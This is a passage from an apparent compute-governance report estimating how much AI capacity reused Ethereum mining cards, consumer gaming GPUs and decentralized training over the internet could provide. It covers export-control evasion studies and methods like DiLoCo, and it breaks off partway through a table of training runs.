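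The computers that hold the cards are another obstacle. Miners typically put about six cards in one machine, and the cards hardly needed to exchange data with it or with each other. According to McDonald, a dedicated mining computer might use as little as 20 watts for everything except its GPUs. Such a machine can run a small model that fits on one card, but it is poorly suited to work that moves a lot of data between cards. Owners can move the cards to better computers, but this adds cost.

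Wear is harder to judge because two cards of the same model and age may be in very different condition. Mining cards ran day and night, which strains fans and memory, and some owners ran them above their standard speed. However, McDonald found that cards drew only about 74% of their rated power while mining.

### Mining-only cards and FPGA boards

Nvidia began selling mining-only cards in 2017 and introduced the CMP series in 2021, partly to leave more of its ordinary cards for gamers. The mining cards have no display outputs, and Nvidia restricted some of their calculations. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (Xing, 2025) estimates from Nvidia's reported revenue that the company sold between 460,000 and 640,000 CMP cards in its 2022 fiscal year. The estimate relies on guesses about which models sold best and excludes cards from 2017 and 2018. McDonald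 calculates that $526 million of sales would correspond to 28 trillion hashes per second, or about 3% of the Ethereum network's total just before mining ended.

Xing tested the CMP 170HX, which uses the same chip design as the A100 with fewer processing units enabled. It has nearly all of the A100's memory bandwidth but only 8 gigabytes of memory. In 32-bit arithmetic it ran at 0.39 trillion operations per second, about 1/32 of the speed the chip could reach without Nvidia's restrictions. Software changes recovered about half of the theoretical speed.

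The card did better at generating text. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it reached 39% to 78% of the speed Xing projected from an A100's results, depending on the precision of the weights. It was much worse at reading prompts, which depends more on arithmetic, and reached at most 45% of the projected speed even with the software changes.

Training on these cards is much less practical. PyTorch, the most widely used software for training neural networks, reached only about 6.3 trillion 16-bit operations per second on the card, against a theoretical 50 trillion. The link to the host computer also carries only about 1 gigabyte per second. If several cards trained Xing's small model together, each would need about 3 seconds at every step to send around 3 gigabytes of corrections to the model. The direct links between H100s could send the same data in less than a hundredth of a second. Xing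 recommends the card for small models and other work limited by memory bandwidth.

The owner of an FPGA mining board can in principle replace the mining circuit with one for a neural network, but a board designed for a hash function that needs little memory may not have enough memory for a language model. FPGA boards were probably a small part of Ethereum mining, since McDonald's description of Ethereum mining hardware covers GPUs and a few ASICs but no FPGAs.

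### The end of Ethereum mining

On September 15, 2022, the Merge replaced mining on Ethereum with a system that chooses who adds the next block according to how much of the currency they have locked up as a deposit, so fast hardware no longer earned anything on Ethereum. De Vries puts miners' income before the change at about $22.1 million a day, while miners of Ethereum Classic, the closest alternative, could share only about $0.5 million a day.

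Some miners switched to other coins anyway. A month later, Ethereum Classic and a spinoff called EthereumPoW had about a fifth of Ethereum's old hash rate. But mining these coins rarely covered the cost of electricity. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (2022) reports that an RTX 3090 had been earning about $2.80 a day. In a quick test after the Merge, it earned $0.65 and used $0.80 of electricity.

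Harper (2022), in *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?*, valued the GPUs mining Ethereum at $7.19 billion and expected only about 16% of the equipment to move to other coins in the long run. Harper expected small miners to sell or scrap the rest, but thought industrial miners might find other computing work for theirs. Many miners had already sold their cards over the summer.

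Nobody counted these cards, but the network's hash rate gives an estimate:

number of cards = network hash rate ÷ hash rate of a typical card

De Vries gives Ethereum's network hash rate as 871 trillion guesses per second on the day before the Merge. The speed of a typical card is less certain. McDonald's benchmarks show a median power draw of 109 watts and an efficiency of about 0.48 million guesses per second per watt by the time of the Merge. At the resulting speed of about 52 million guesses per second per card, the network would have needed about 17 million cards. The cards on HiveOS were less efficient, at about 0.34 million guesses per second per watt, which implies slower cards and more of them. Some miners had faster cards. Blockworks' *Miners Hive Blockchain Technologies, Hut 8 Prep for Ethereum Merge* reports that the mining company HIVE had about 38,000 professional Nvidia cards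 making 2.8 trillion guesses per second, or about 74 million per card.

| Typical card | Guesses per second | Implied number of cards |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 Ti, a top GPU (De Vries) | 132 million | 7 million |
| Average of HIVE's fleet (Blockworks) | 74 million | 12 million |
| Median power at the efficiency of 2022 benchmarks (McDonald) | 52 million | 17 million |
| Median power at the efficiency of the HiveOS mix (McDonald) | 37 million | 24 million |

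All four figures are based on the assumption that GPUs did all the mining, but ASICs did some of it. One ASIC, the Jasminer X4, could make as many guesses as 48 typical cards, so the number of GPUs could be well below these estimates. Still, 17 million is in line with other evidence. Tom's Hardware wrote that the total was probably close to 20 million. Its earlier article, *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze*, estimated from spending and average prices that miners bought about 14.2 million cards between late 2020 and early 2022, and many miners were also using older cards.

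Cards from that buying spree are now roughly five or six years old, and the RX 580 dates from 2017. De Vries notes that former mining devices cannot be tracked to their new uses, which may include AI, cloud computing or a few hours of gaming a day, and second-hand sales leave few records.

### How mining companies moved into AI

HIVE is the best-documented case of a company reusing its cards. Its fleet included A40s, a data-center model. In *HIVE's Evolution Continues with GPU Cloud Venture*, the company announced that it was turning all 38,000 GPUs into cloud infrastructure. Bitcoin News (2023) reported that about 2,600 of them were working on platforms for high-performance computing (HPC), the category in which mining companies report their AI business. That was only about 7% of the fleet. HIVE's chief executive told Fintech.ca that the company needed more servers before it could use more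 GPUs for AI, and that the fleet was still mining smaller cryptocurrencies.

The old cards have done some AI work. Value the Markets' *HIVE's Innovation in AI Training Across Borders* (2026) describes a two-month project in which Columbia University researchers in New York trained language models on HIVE's A40s in Paraguay. But HIVE's AI business has grown mainly through new hardware. For the year to March 2026, HIVE Digital Technologies (2026) reported HPC revenue of $19.5 million out of a total of $297.8 million, and attributed the increase to a cluster of new Nvidia H200s and strong demand on GPU marketplaces. In the quarter to September, HPC revenue was $8.8 million out of $84.9 million, and the company's *HIVE Reports Q2 Revenue of $84.9 Million* (2026) gives a new B200 cluster as a main reason for the growth.

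HIVE had about 5,500 GPUs in its cloud in June 2026, including 504 B200s, so no more than about 5,000 can have come from the mining fleet. If all 5,000 were A40s, which each perform about 150 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, they would equal around 750 H100s. The Block's *HIVE reports $79 million quarterly net loss as bitcoin mining revenue falls* (2026) describes two deals for which HIVE will supply a total of 4,320 new Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. Each is more than twice as fast as an H100, so the two deals will provide over ten times the capacity of the old cards.

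CoreWeave began in 2017 as an Ethereum-mining company called Atlantic Crypto. By the end of 2024, it had raised $12.9 billion in debt secured on its assets, as Fortune (2025) reports from its stock-market filing. The same filing, summarized in TheEnergyMag's *CoreWeave Reports $1.9B AI Revenue in IPO with 62% Margin* (2025), shows that revenue rose from $15.8 million in 2022 to $1.92 billion in 2024. Old mining cards could not have supported this 120-fold increase; CoreWeave bought new data-center GPUs.

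Bitcoin miners had no chips worth reusing, but their sites had large electricity connections. Many now rent out space, power and cooling to companies that bring their own AI servers, a business called colocation. Core Scientific, which counts CoreWeave among its main customers, has gone furthest. CryptoPotato's *Core Scientific to Exit Bitcoin Mining by 2027* (2026) reports that colocation brought in $215.4 million of the company's $232.9 million revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The company was billing customers for 485 megawatts and had nearly 50% fewer mining machines online than at the end of 2025.

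Other miners are following at different speeds. S&P Global (2026) collected analysts' forecasts of the share of each company's 2026 revenue that would come from HPC. The forecast share was about 70% for IREN, Core Scientific and Terawulf, 34% for Cipher Mining, 15% for HIVE and 13% for Riot.

Even the mining sites often need rebuilding before they can be used for AI. HIVE mines Bitcoin in what it calls Tier I data centers, the most basic grade, but does its AI computing in Tier III facilities, which have enough spare equipment to keep running during maintenance. It plans to provide AI computing at a 70-megawatt site in New Brunswick that it bought for mining.

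Converted mining sites matter much less for chip monitoring than reused mining cards, because a company that fills an old mining hall with new Nvidia servers has bought or rented chips that appear in ordinary sales records. HIVE, for example, announces exactly how many GPUs it buys. The main complication is that mining and AI can look alike in a site's electricity records.

### How much capacity the old chips add

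Together, the Ethereum cards could supply only a small share of the world's AI compute. Xing lists two mid-range CMP cards at about 22 trillion 16-bit operations per second each. If the average card performs 20 trillion, it equals about 0.02 H100s, and all 17 million cards equal about 340,000. That is a little over 2% of the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide in January 2026. Newer gaming cards with special circuits for matrix multiplication can be several times faster, while an RX 580 is less than half as fast. If the average were three times higher, the total would be about 7% of the world's stock.

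The comparison is more favorable for memory bandwidth. At 8,192 bytes per guess, the network was reading about 7.1 billion gigabytes per second, which equals the combined memory bandwidth of 2.1 million H100s. That total includes the ASICs, so it is an upper limit for the graphics cards. The comparison is also relevant only to small models that fit on one card and serve one user at a time.

Running costs make large-scale reuse unattractive to anyone who can buy newer chips. Matching one H100's arithmetic speed would take about 50 cards that each perform 20 trillion operations per second. Even if each card drew only the 109 watts it used while mining, together they would use about 5.5 kilowatts, compared with 0.7 for the H100. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost about $21,000 over five years, most of the $25,000 price of an H100. A buyer who cannot legally get an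 H100 might accept that cost, but would still have to divide the work among 50 cards with little memory each.

Companies have documented very little reuse by comparison, and HIVE's share is at most about 750 H100-equivalents. Private use is unknown. If one in ten of the 17 million cards were running AI models all day, they would add about 34,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.2% of the world's stock. The true figure is probably lower, since many cards have broken down or gone to gamers. Most of the remaining cards are ordinary consumer GPUs, so an overseer would have little reason to count them separately from gaming cards of the same models.

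## How useful are consumer graphics cards for large AI workloads?

A single high-end gaming card can run a capable AI model for one person, or adapt that model to a new purpose. Training one of the largest models would take several hundred thousand such cards. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has about a fifth of the arithmetic speed and a little over half the memory bandwidth of the H100, a data-center GPU. Chinese companies have used gaming cards in place of data-center GPUs they can't get under US export controls, and one think tank estimated that China could collect hundreds of thousands or millions of the cards within ten years. Collecting them now looks less attractive than when that estimate was published, because the cards cost much more and data-center GPUs have improved faster.

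### The RTX 5090 beside two data-center GPUs

Nvidia's newest data-center GPU is Rubin. Its first production shipments brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter ending October 25, 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). The table compares Rubin with the H100 and the RTX 5090, which went on sale in January 2025. The RTX 5090's specifications are from Nvidia's description of its gaming chips, and Rubin's are from Nvidia's product page.

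| | RTX 5090 | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit operations per second | 210 trillion | 989 trillion | 4,000 trillion |
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,792 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | 19,200 GB/s |
| Link to nearby chips, each way | about 64 GB/s | 450 GB/s | 1,500 GB/s |
| Power | 575 W | 700 W | about 2,500 W, with its share of the data center |
| Price | $1,999 at launch, about $5,000 now | about $25,000 | no public price |

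Tom's Hardware found no RTX 5090 in the US for less than $4,999 (*Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*). Nvidia sells Rubin in servers and racks, not as single cards. The estimated $21 million price of a rack of Rubin Ultra, a more powerful version, gives a sense of the scale of such purchases (Mujtaba, 2026, *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million*). Few buyers can spend that much, and a seller is likely to know who they are, whereas anyone can buy a gaming card from a shop.

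The table gives the RTX 5090's arithmetic speed when the running total of its multiplications is kept in 32 bits. Developers normally use 32 bits for this in training because a 16-bit total loses accuracy over thousands of additions. With a 16-bit total, the card runs twice as fast, at 419 trillion operations per second. TPP is based on a chip's highest speed, so the card's rating is 6,704, or 0.42 of an H100's, though 0.21 is more realistic for training.

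### What the differences mean for training

Training depends heavily on arithmetic, and one Rubin matches the peak speed of 19 RTX 5090s. Those 19 cards would cost about $95,000 at current prices and draw 11 kilowatts, more than four times the Rubin's power draw. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost about $37,000 over five years, so a buyer who could get either would do better with the Rubin even if it also cost $95,000.

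A chip's memory limits the size of the model it can train. At the NeuronFabric design's figure of about 10 bytes per parameter, an RTX 5090 can hold a model of about 3 billion parameters during training, and a Rubin can hold one of about 29 billion, before counting activations. Anyone training a larger model has to divide it among several chips.

The RTX 5090 has no direct link to other cards, so data sent between cards has to pass through the computer's PCI Express slot. This slows the training of a small model only slightly. When several cards train copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on different data, each card has to share about 6 gigabytes of corrections after every step. Sharing them takes a tenth of a second, while processing 8,000 tokens takes around 2 seconds at 30% of the card's peak speed.

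The slowdown is worse for larger models. If the cards divide each layer of the model, they have to exchange results several times per layer and often sit idle while they wait. Connecting many computers adds another bottleneck, because a gaming card has no network connection of its own. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* lists 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second of networking for each B300, the data-center GPU that preceded Rubin. Two B300s in different servers can therefore exchange data faster than two RTX 5090s in the same computer.

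It would take about 470,000 RTX 5090s to match 100,000 H100s on a training run the size of Grok 4's. They would cost around $2.4 billion, nearly the same as the H100s, but draw 270 megawatts instead of 70. These figures assume that the RTX 5090s reach the same share of their peak speed as the H100s, which is optimistic because the links between RTX 5090s are slow. The power use alone would make such a run hard to hide at a single site, though this leaves open whether developers could spread it over many sites.

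### What they mean for inference

Generating text for one user depends mainly on memory size and speed. Qwen3 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 33 billion parameters, needs 16.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. It fits on one RTX 5090, with space left for the text of a conversation. The card must read the whole model for each token, which limits it to 109 tokens per second. That is far faster than anyone reads, though a Rubin could reach about 1,160.

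Mixture-of-experts models need much less reading because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Another Alibaba model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, has about 30 billion parameters but uses around 3 billion for each token, or 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. The same card could then generate up to about 1,200 tokens per second. The whole model still has to fit in memory, because the next token may use different parameters.

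Slow links between graphics cards do little harm when the cards split a model for inference. If one card holds the first half of the layers and a second holds the rest, the first sends the second one list of activations for each token. A list of 8,000 numbers at 16 bits each is 16 kilobytes, and a PCI Express slot could carry about 4 million such lists per second. An owner can therefore add cards to run a model that is too big for one card.

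Arithmetic speed matters more when a chip serves many users at once. The RTX 5090 can perform 838 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, which is 42% of an H100's speed, while the multipliers in the V80, an FPGA, reach less than 4%. However, each conversation takes up its own memory, so the RTX 5090 is likely to run out of memory before it reaches that speed.

### The IAPS study of a Chinese stockpile

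*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examines whether China could get around export controls by buying gaming cards. The researchers, writing before OpenAI released GPT-5, used simulations to estimate how many high-end cards a determined Chinese buyer could acquire by 2035. They estimated how well the cards would perform by reviewing the technical literature and interviewing experts in distributed computing.

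The simulations cover three scenarios. In the baseline, the buyer imports cards legally and avoids provoking the US and its allies into stricter controls. IAPS considers this likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking mostly succeed and policy on gaming cards changes little. In the massive investment scenario, the buyer spends heavily and keeps broad access to the market. IAPS finds this implausible, because BIS would probably respond to imports on that scale, and treats the result as an upper limit. In the improved enforcement scenario, the buyer can buy fewer cards legally and has to smuggle others.

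IAPS concluded that a well-funded effort could produce a supercomputer of hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming GPUs over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number to roughly a third. At the time, high-end gaming GPUs cost less than a tenth as much as data-center GPUs and offered three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. But IAPS estimated that data-center GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as gaming GPUs in 2025, and about five times as fast by 2035.

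In IAPS's view, such a stockpile would be enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much compute as the researchers expected GPT-5 to use. It would not be enough for China to keep up with the most advanced developers, and it would probably provide no more than about a fifth as much compute as AI chips made in China. That share depends on a forecast of Chinese production, so the stockpile would matter more if Chinese factories produced less than forecast.

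For the same reason, IAPS thought that whether China pursued a stockpile would depend largely on its own chip industry. The researchers expected Chinese AI chips to perform about as well as high-end gaming cards. If China could make enough of these chips and develop good software for them, it would have little reason to use gaming cards for long. Smuggled data-center GPUs and computing rented abroad could also make the cards unnecessary.

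The study describes several practical obstacles to using gaming cards in data centers. Nvidia's license for its gaming driver, the software a computer uses to control the card, prohibits this use, and owners who do it anyway get limited support and warranty cover. The license matters to an established cloud company because Nvidia could identify and sue it, but it is unlikely to deter a lab already trying to get around export controls.

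The cards' size and shape are also a problem. Manufacturers design gaming cards for desktop computers, which have room for large fans, but servers hold many cards close together. IAPS judged that a substantial engineering effort could overcome all these obstacles, leaving lower speed and memory bandwidth as the main disadvantages.

Manufacturers have a commercial reason to keep gaming cards from competing with their expensive data-center products, and IAPS notes that Nvidia had artificially limited the AI performance of some. But if Nvidia could sell only gaming cards in China, it would have a reason to make them better at AI. IAPS recommends that manufacturers void the warranty on gaming cards used in data centers in countries of concern, stop supporting those cards, and differentiate future gaming cards more clearly from data-center GPUs. It also wants BIS to monitor how many gaming cards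 reach those countries and whether buyers use them for large AI workloads.

### How the forecasts compare with events

The gap between data center chips and gaming cards has grown faster than IAPS expected, at least in peak speed. An H100 has six times the peak speed of the RTX 4090, the top gaming card of its generation. Nvidia's figures imply that the B300 performs 2,250 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, about 11 times the RTX 5090's speed, and that Rubin is 19 times as fast as the 5090. If the gaming cards keep their running totals in 16 bits, these ratios fall by half to about 3, 5 and 10. Even then, the gap has already passed the fivefold difference that IAPS forecast for 2035. IAPS was estimating training speed in practice, which can differ from peak speed, but slow links between gaming cards would tend to put them further behind.

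Gaming cards have improved slowly for large AI workloads. The RTX 5090 uses the same manufacturing process as the RTX 4090 and is 27% faster in 16-bit arithmetic, but it draws 28% more power. Nvidia (2026) lists a maximum of about 14.3 kilowatts for a server with eight B200s, which have the same 16-bit speed as the B300. The server does about 3.5 times as much arithmetic per watt as the RTX 5090, even though its power figure includes the processors and other equipment around the GPUs. The RTX 5090 has 78% more memory bandwidth than the RTX 4090, so it improves more on the older card for running models than for training them.

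The price advantage that IAPS found has mostly disappeared. At its launch price, the RTX 5090 offered 2.6 times as much arithmetic per dollar as a $25,000 H100, or 5.3 times with 16-bit totals. At $5,000, it offers 1.1 times as much, or 2.1 times with 16-bit totals. But the H100 price is an average from earlier sales, and data-center computing has also become more expensive. Observer reported that Nvidia's interim chief executive said customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper processors, the H100's generation, had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate.

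The cause is a shortage that IAPS did not anticipate. IAPS expected tighter export controls to limit the supply of gaming cards, but Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* explains that memory makers have shifted production toward the high-bandwidth memory used in data-center GPUs, leaving less for other products. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices had risen 35% in three months, and mentions reports that the RTX 5090 was in especially short supply. TechRadar's *'GPU pricing to climb significantly' warns PC maker* reports a rumor that Nvidia may stop making the RTX 5090. A buyer seeking hundreds of thousands of cards would now have to outbid gamers around the world.

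China has also obtained large numbers of better chips. Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper data-center products there in the quarter to October 2026. At $25,000 each, that would be up to 96,000 GPUs, with the combined arithmetic speed of about 450,000 RTX 5090s. Legal shipments in one quarter may therefore have provided as much computing power as a stockpile of gaming cards that IAPS thought could take years to build.

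China may import more data-center chips. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that exporting the full US cap of 890,000 H200s, Hopper chips with more memory than the H100, would raise China's total processing power by over 250% from its projected 2026 level. But Nvidia assumes no data-center compute revenue from China in its forecast for the following quarter, so this supply could stop again. Smuggling is another source. C4ADS (2026), a research group, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries.

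Reproducing GPT-4 matters much less now as a measure of what a stockpile of GPUs could do. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 scored 31% in June 2023 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. By March 2025, Google's Gemma 3 27B, which is small enough to run on one gaming card, scored 43%. Google released the weights publicly, so nobody needs a stockpile to obtain a model at that level.

### Gaming cards rebuilt for servers

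The clearest account of Chinese companies using gaming cards for AI comes from the Financial Times, which spoke to factory managers and chip buyers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*, one manager's factory took apart more than 4,000 cards in December 2023, up from about 1,000 in November. Workers moved the main components to new circuit boards for AI use. The customers were mainly public enterprises and small AI labs that had not stockpiled enough data-center GPUs before the US tightened export controls that October.

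Most of the cards were RTX 4090s, which the October rules also blocked from sale in China. Factories soon began buying the RTX 4090D, a slightly slower version that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, to test whether it was worth converting. IAPS cites other news reports of workshops that gave gaming cards more memory or made them fit better in servers, and of resellers stockpiling cards.

These numbers are small beside the largest AI clusters. At peak speed, 4,000 RTX 4090s equal about 670 H100s, so a factory that kept up the December pace for a year would produce the equivalent of around 8,000 H100s, still fewer than the 10,000 processors at the bottom of Barnett's range for training a frontier model. Other factories were doing similar work, which would raise the total. But the December figure is one manager's account of a single month just after a ban, when demand was probably unusually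 high, so it is weak evidence of a normal year's output.

Nvidia replied that this is not a viable way to build AI clusters. The company has an interest in selling data-center GPUs, but the specifications support its claim for training large models. Data Center Dynamics reports that gaming chips are less capable of the high-precision calculations that such training needs. The claim is less convincing for the customers the factory managers described, because a small lab that wants to run or adapt an existing model may need only a few cards in one server.

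### Which models run on one or a few cards

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a single top gaming card could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months before. The best model in the comparison at that time, xAI's Grok 4, scored 87%. Epoch AI cautions that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

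According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the same research, an RTX 5090 can hold a model of up to about 40 billion parameters, compared with about 28 billion for the RTX 4090. The strongest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are far larger. Since January 2026 they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to a later analysis by Epoch AI. The next table shows how many RTX 5090s it would take just to hold the parameters of several open-weight models.

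| Model | Parameters | Size at about 4 bits each | Minimum number of RTX 5090s |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 22 billion | 11 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 33 billion | 16.5 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | 118 GB | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,500 GB | 47 |

Four cards cost about $20,000 and draw 2.3 kilowatts, which is within reach of a small company or a wealthy hobbyist. Forty-seven cost about $235,000, draw 27 kilowatts and need several computers. A lab could afford this, but six Rubins would hold the same model and have much faster links between them.

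Smaller models may narrow this gap. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, predicted that in roughly 18 months a model running on a single RTX 5090 would match GLM 5.2, a large open-weight model. The prediction comes from a conference talk and may be too optimistic, but it is consistent with the trend that Epoch AI measured. If that trend continues, cards that people already own will be able to run better models.

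Adapting a model also takes far less hardware than training it from scratch. Fine-tuning trains an existing model a little further on new data, and a common method keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of extra ones. Qwen3 32B's original weights take up 16.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Extra weights equal to 1% of the model would need another 3.3 gigabytes at 10 bytes each, leaving about 12 gigabytes of an RTX 5090's memory for activations. Training all of the model's weights in the ordinary way would take 330 gigabytes.

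Gaming cards are a bigger problem for overseeing how people run and adapt models than for overseeing frontier training. A training run on 470,000 cards would leave evidence in sales records and electricity use. A person who fine-tunes a downloaded model at home needs only one card. It draws less power than an electric kettle, and millions of people might buy the same card for games. The experiment that removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat also needed only one GPU.

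AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, can use up to 15 times as many tokens as ordinary AI applications, according to Nvidia. One RTX 5090 could run only a few agents on a medium-sized model. Someone who wanted to run many thousands at once would need many cards, and would again have good reason to prefer data-center GPUs.

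## Can scattered or mismatched chips train a large model together?

Computers in different places can train one AI model together over the internet, which is called decentralized training. The largest documented run produced Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, using data-center GPUs and about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The largest run on mostly consumer cards used about a fifteenth as much compute as Covenant-72B. Scattered cards are better suited to work that needs little communication between them, such as running finished models or generating data for further training.

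### Why training chips keep exchanging data

Developers usually speed up training by giving each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the data. After each batch, every group calculates a correction for each parameter. The groups then average their corrections and all make the same change, so their copies stay identical. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains that chips in a data center update each other several times per second.

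Over the internet, the exchange can take far longer than the calculation. With 2 bytes per correction, a 7-billion-parameter model produces this much data at every step:

7 billion × 2 bytes = 14 gigabytes = 112 gigabits

A 1-gigabit-per-second line needs 112 seconds to send each step's corrections, while the direct links between H100s in one server need about 0.03 seconds. Over 60,000 steps, the number in one of the runs described below, sending corrections over the slower line would take 78 days. That estimate is optimistic. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agora* that a standard averaging method moves about twice as much data over each member's line.

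Home connections are slower still. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second. It calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model like DeepSeek-V3 at that speed would take 5,000 years if the members synchronized after every batch.

### Synchronizing less often

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, greatly reduces how often sites exchange data. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a set number of steps, perhaps several hundred, without contacting the others. It then calculates how much each weight has changed, and the sites average these changes.

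Suppose a weight starts at 0.50 and three sites move it to 0.53, 0.56 and 0.59. The average change is 0.06. DiLoCo also adds momentum from earlier rounds, so changes that keep going in the same direction build up. Every site then starts the next round from the same new weights. Momentum produced much better models than plain averaging, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper from Google.

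If the 7-billion-parameter model synchronizes every 500 steps, it needs 120 exchanges over the whole run, and sending the data takes less than four hours in total instead of 78 days. Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo's developers trained with up to 500 steps between exchanges and lost only a little performance.

Sites can also make each exchange smaller. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, divided the model's weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position:

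64 × 14 bits ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per parameter

This is 146 times less data than sending every change at 32 bits. For the 7-billion-parameter model, an exchange would take about 1.5 seconds on the same 1-gigabit line. Each site keeps a running record of what it left out and adds it to later rounds, so small but persistent changes eventually get through. *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combined several such techniques to train a 107-billion-parameter model over a 1-gigabit network, 357 times as fast as ordinary synchronization.

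The savings come with some loss of quality, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI cites experiments by Charles and colleagues in which going from one site to eight did as much harm as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that pattern to 10,000 sites, Epoch AI estimates that a pool would need six times as much compute as a single data center to reach the same performance. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) is more hopeful, citing the same team's finding that these methods become more effective as models grow and sometimes outperform ordinary training. The two findings are compatible, since the penalty depends on the number of sites and the benefit on the size of the model. They suggest that a few well-equipped sites have much better prospects than thousands of home computers.

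### Slow members, small memories and different software

When all the sites in a pool synchronize at once, they have to wait for the slowest one. A site with a 100-megabit-per-second connection needs almost 19 minutes to send 14 gigabytes. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reproduces this problem with eight A100 nodes, one of which has only a tenth or a fifth of the others' bandwidth and delays every DiLoCo exchange. The paper's alternative lets the slow node do fewer training steps per round, for example 15 instead of 30, so that it has time to send its results.

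Ignoring failed exchanges is risky because DiLoCo relies on exchanges to remove the disagreement between copies of the model. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) warns that training may become unstable if that disagreement remains. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo uses a coordinator that goes ahead once enough members have reported, and gives more weight to members that have processed more data. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with frequent failures, 16 loosely linked groups spent 86% of their time on useful work, compared with 40% for a single tightly linked group.

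Chips also differ in speed. Snewin estimates in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that a T4, an old data-center GPU, takes about five times as long as an RTX 3090 to process the same batch. Pluralis, a company that organizes public training runs, therefore sends more work to faster cards. Its software originally gave work to newly joined cards first to test them, but slow cards kept joining and leaving, which held up the whole network. So the engineers moved newly joined cards to the back of the queue.

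Limited memory is a bigger problem, because each DiLoCo site must hold the whole model. At about 10 bytes per parameter, training Covenant-72B takes 720 gigabytes, the combined memory of about 23 RTX 5090s. Cruz argues in *Orion-100B* that this shuts out almost everyone, since each member of the Covenant pool needed eight B200s, which together rent for about $50 an hour.

The alternative is to split the model's layers among the members, which is called pipeline parallelism. Activations then have to travel forward and corrections back for every batch, so the members can't save up hundreds of steps and exchange data once. Avraham and colleagues give the arithmetic for an 8.6-billion-parameter model that represents each token as 5,120 numbers. Passing on a text of 4,096 tokens at 32 bits per number takes:

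4,096 × 5,120 × 32 ≈ 671 million bits

That transfer takes 3.4 seconds on a 200-megabit line at every boundary between members. To shorten the delay, Avraham and colleagues restricted what each layer can add to the activations, so that about 50 numbers per token describe the result exactly. This cuts the transfer to about 0.03 seconds.

This restriction leaves the model with 8.6 billion parameters to train, instead of about 12 billion for an unrestricted model of the same dimensions. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) finds that compressing activations can reduce a model's performance, and that letting well-connected groups skip the compression limits the damage. Communication takes up a smaller share of the time in larger models, because doubling a model's width doubles the data that members send but quadruples the arithmetic.

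Different makes of chip need different software too. AMD's and Apple's chips cannot directly run programs written for Nvidia's CUDA system, and an FPGA needs its own circuit design. An operator could write a version of the training software for each type of chip and have the chips exchange numbers in a common format, but would then have to maintain every version and make sure their results agreed. The Covenant-72B, Orion-100B and Pluralis-8B runs avoided the problem by using only Nvidia GPUs. Pluralis also required at least 24 gigabytes of GPU memory, which rules out the 8-gigabyte cards common in Ethereum mining.

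### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The table uses this formula for every run except Pluralis-8B, for which Avraham and colleagues measured the total. Details of the smaller Pluralis runs come from Pluralis' *What is Agora?* and from Snewin. The last column compares each run with the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

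| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Hardware | Total FLOP | Grok 4's FLOP as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience 40B, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Servers in several data centers | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 |
| Node0-7.5B, September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | More than 1,700 consumer GPUs | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 300,000 |
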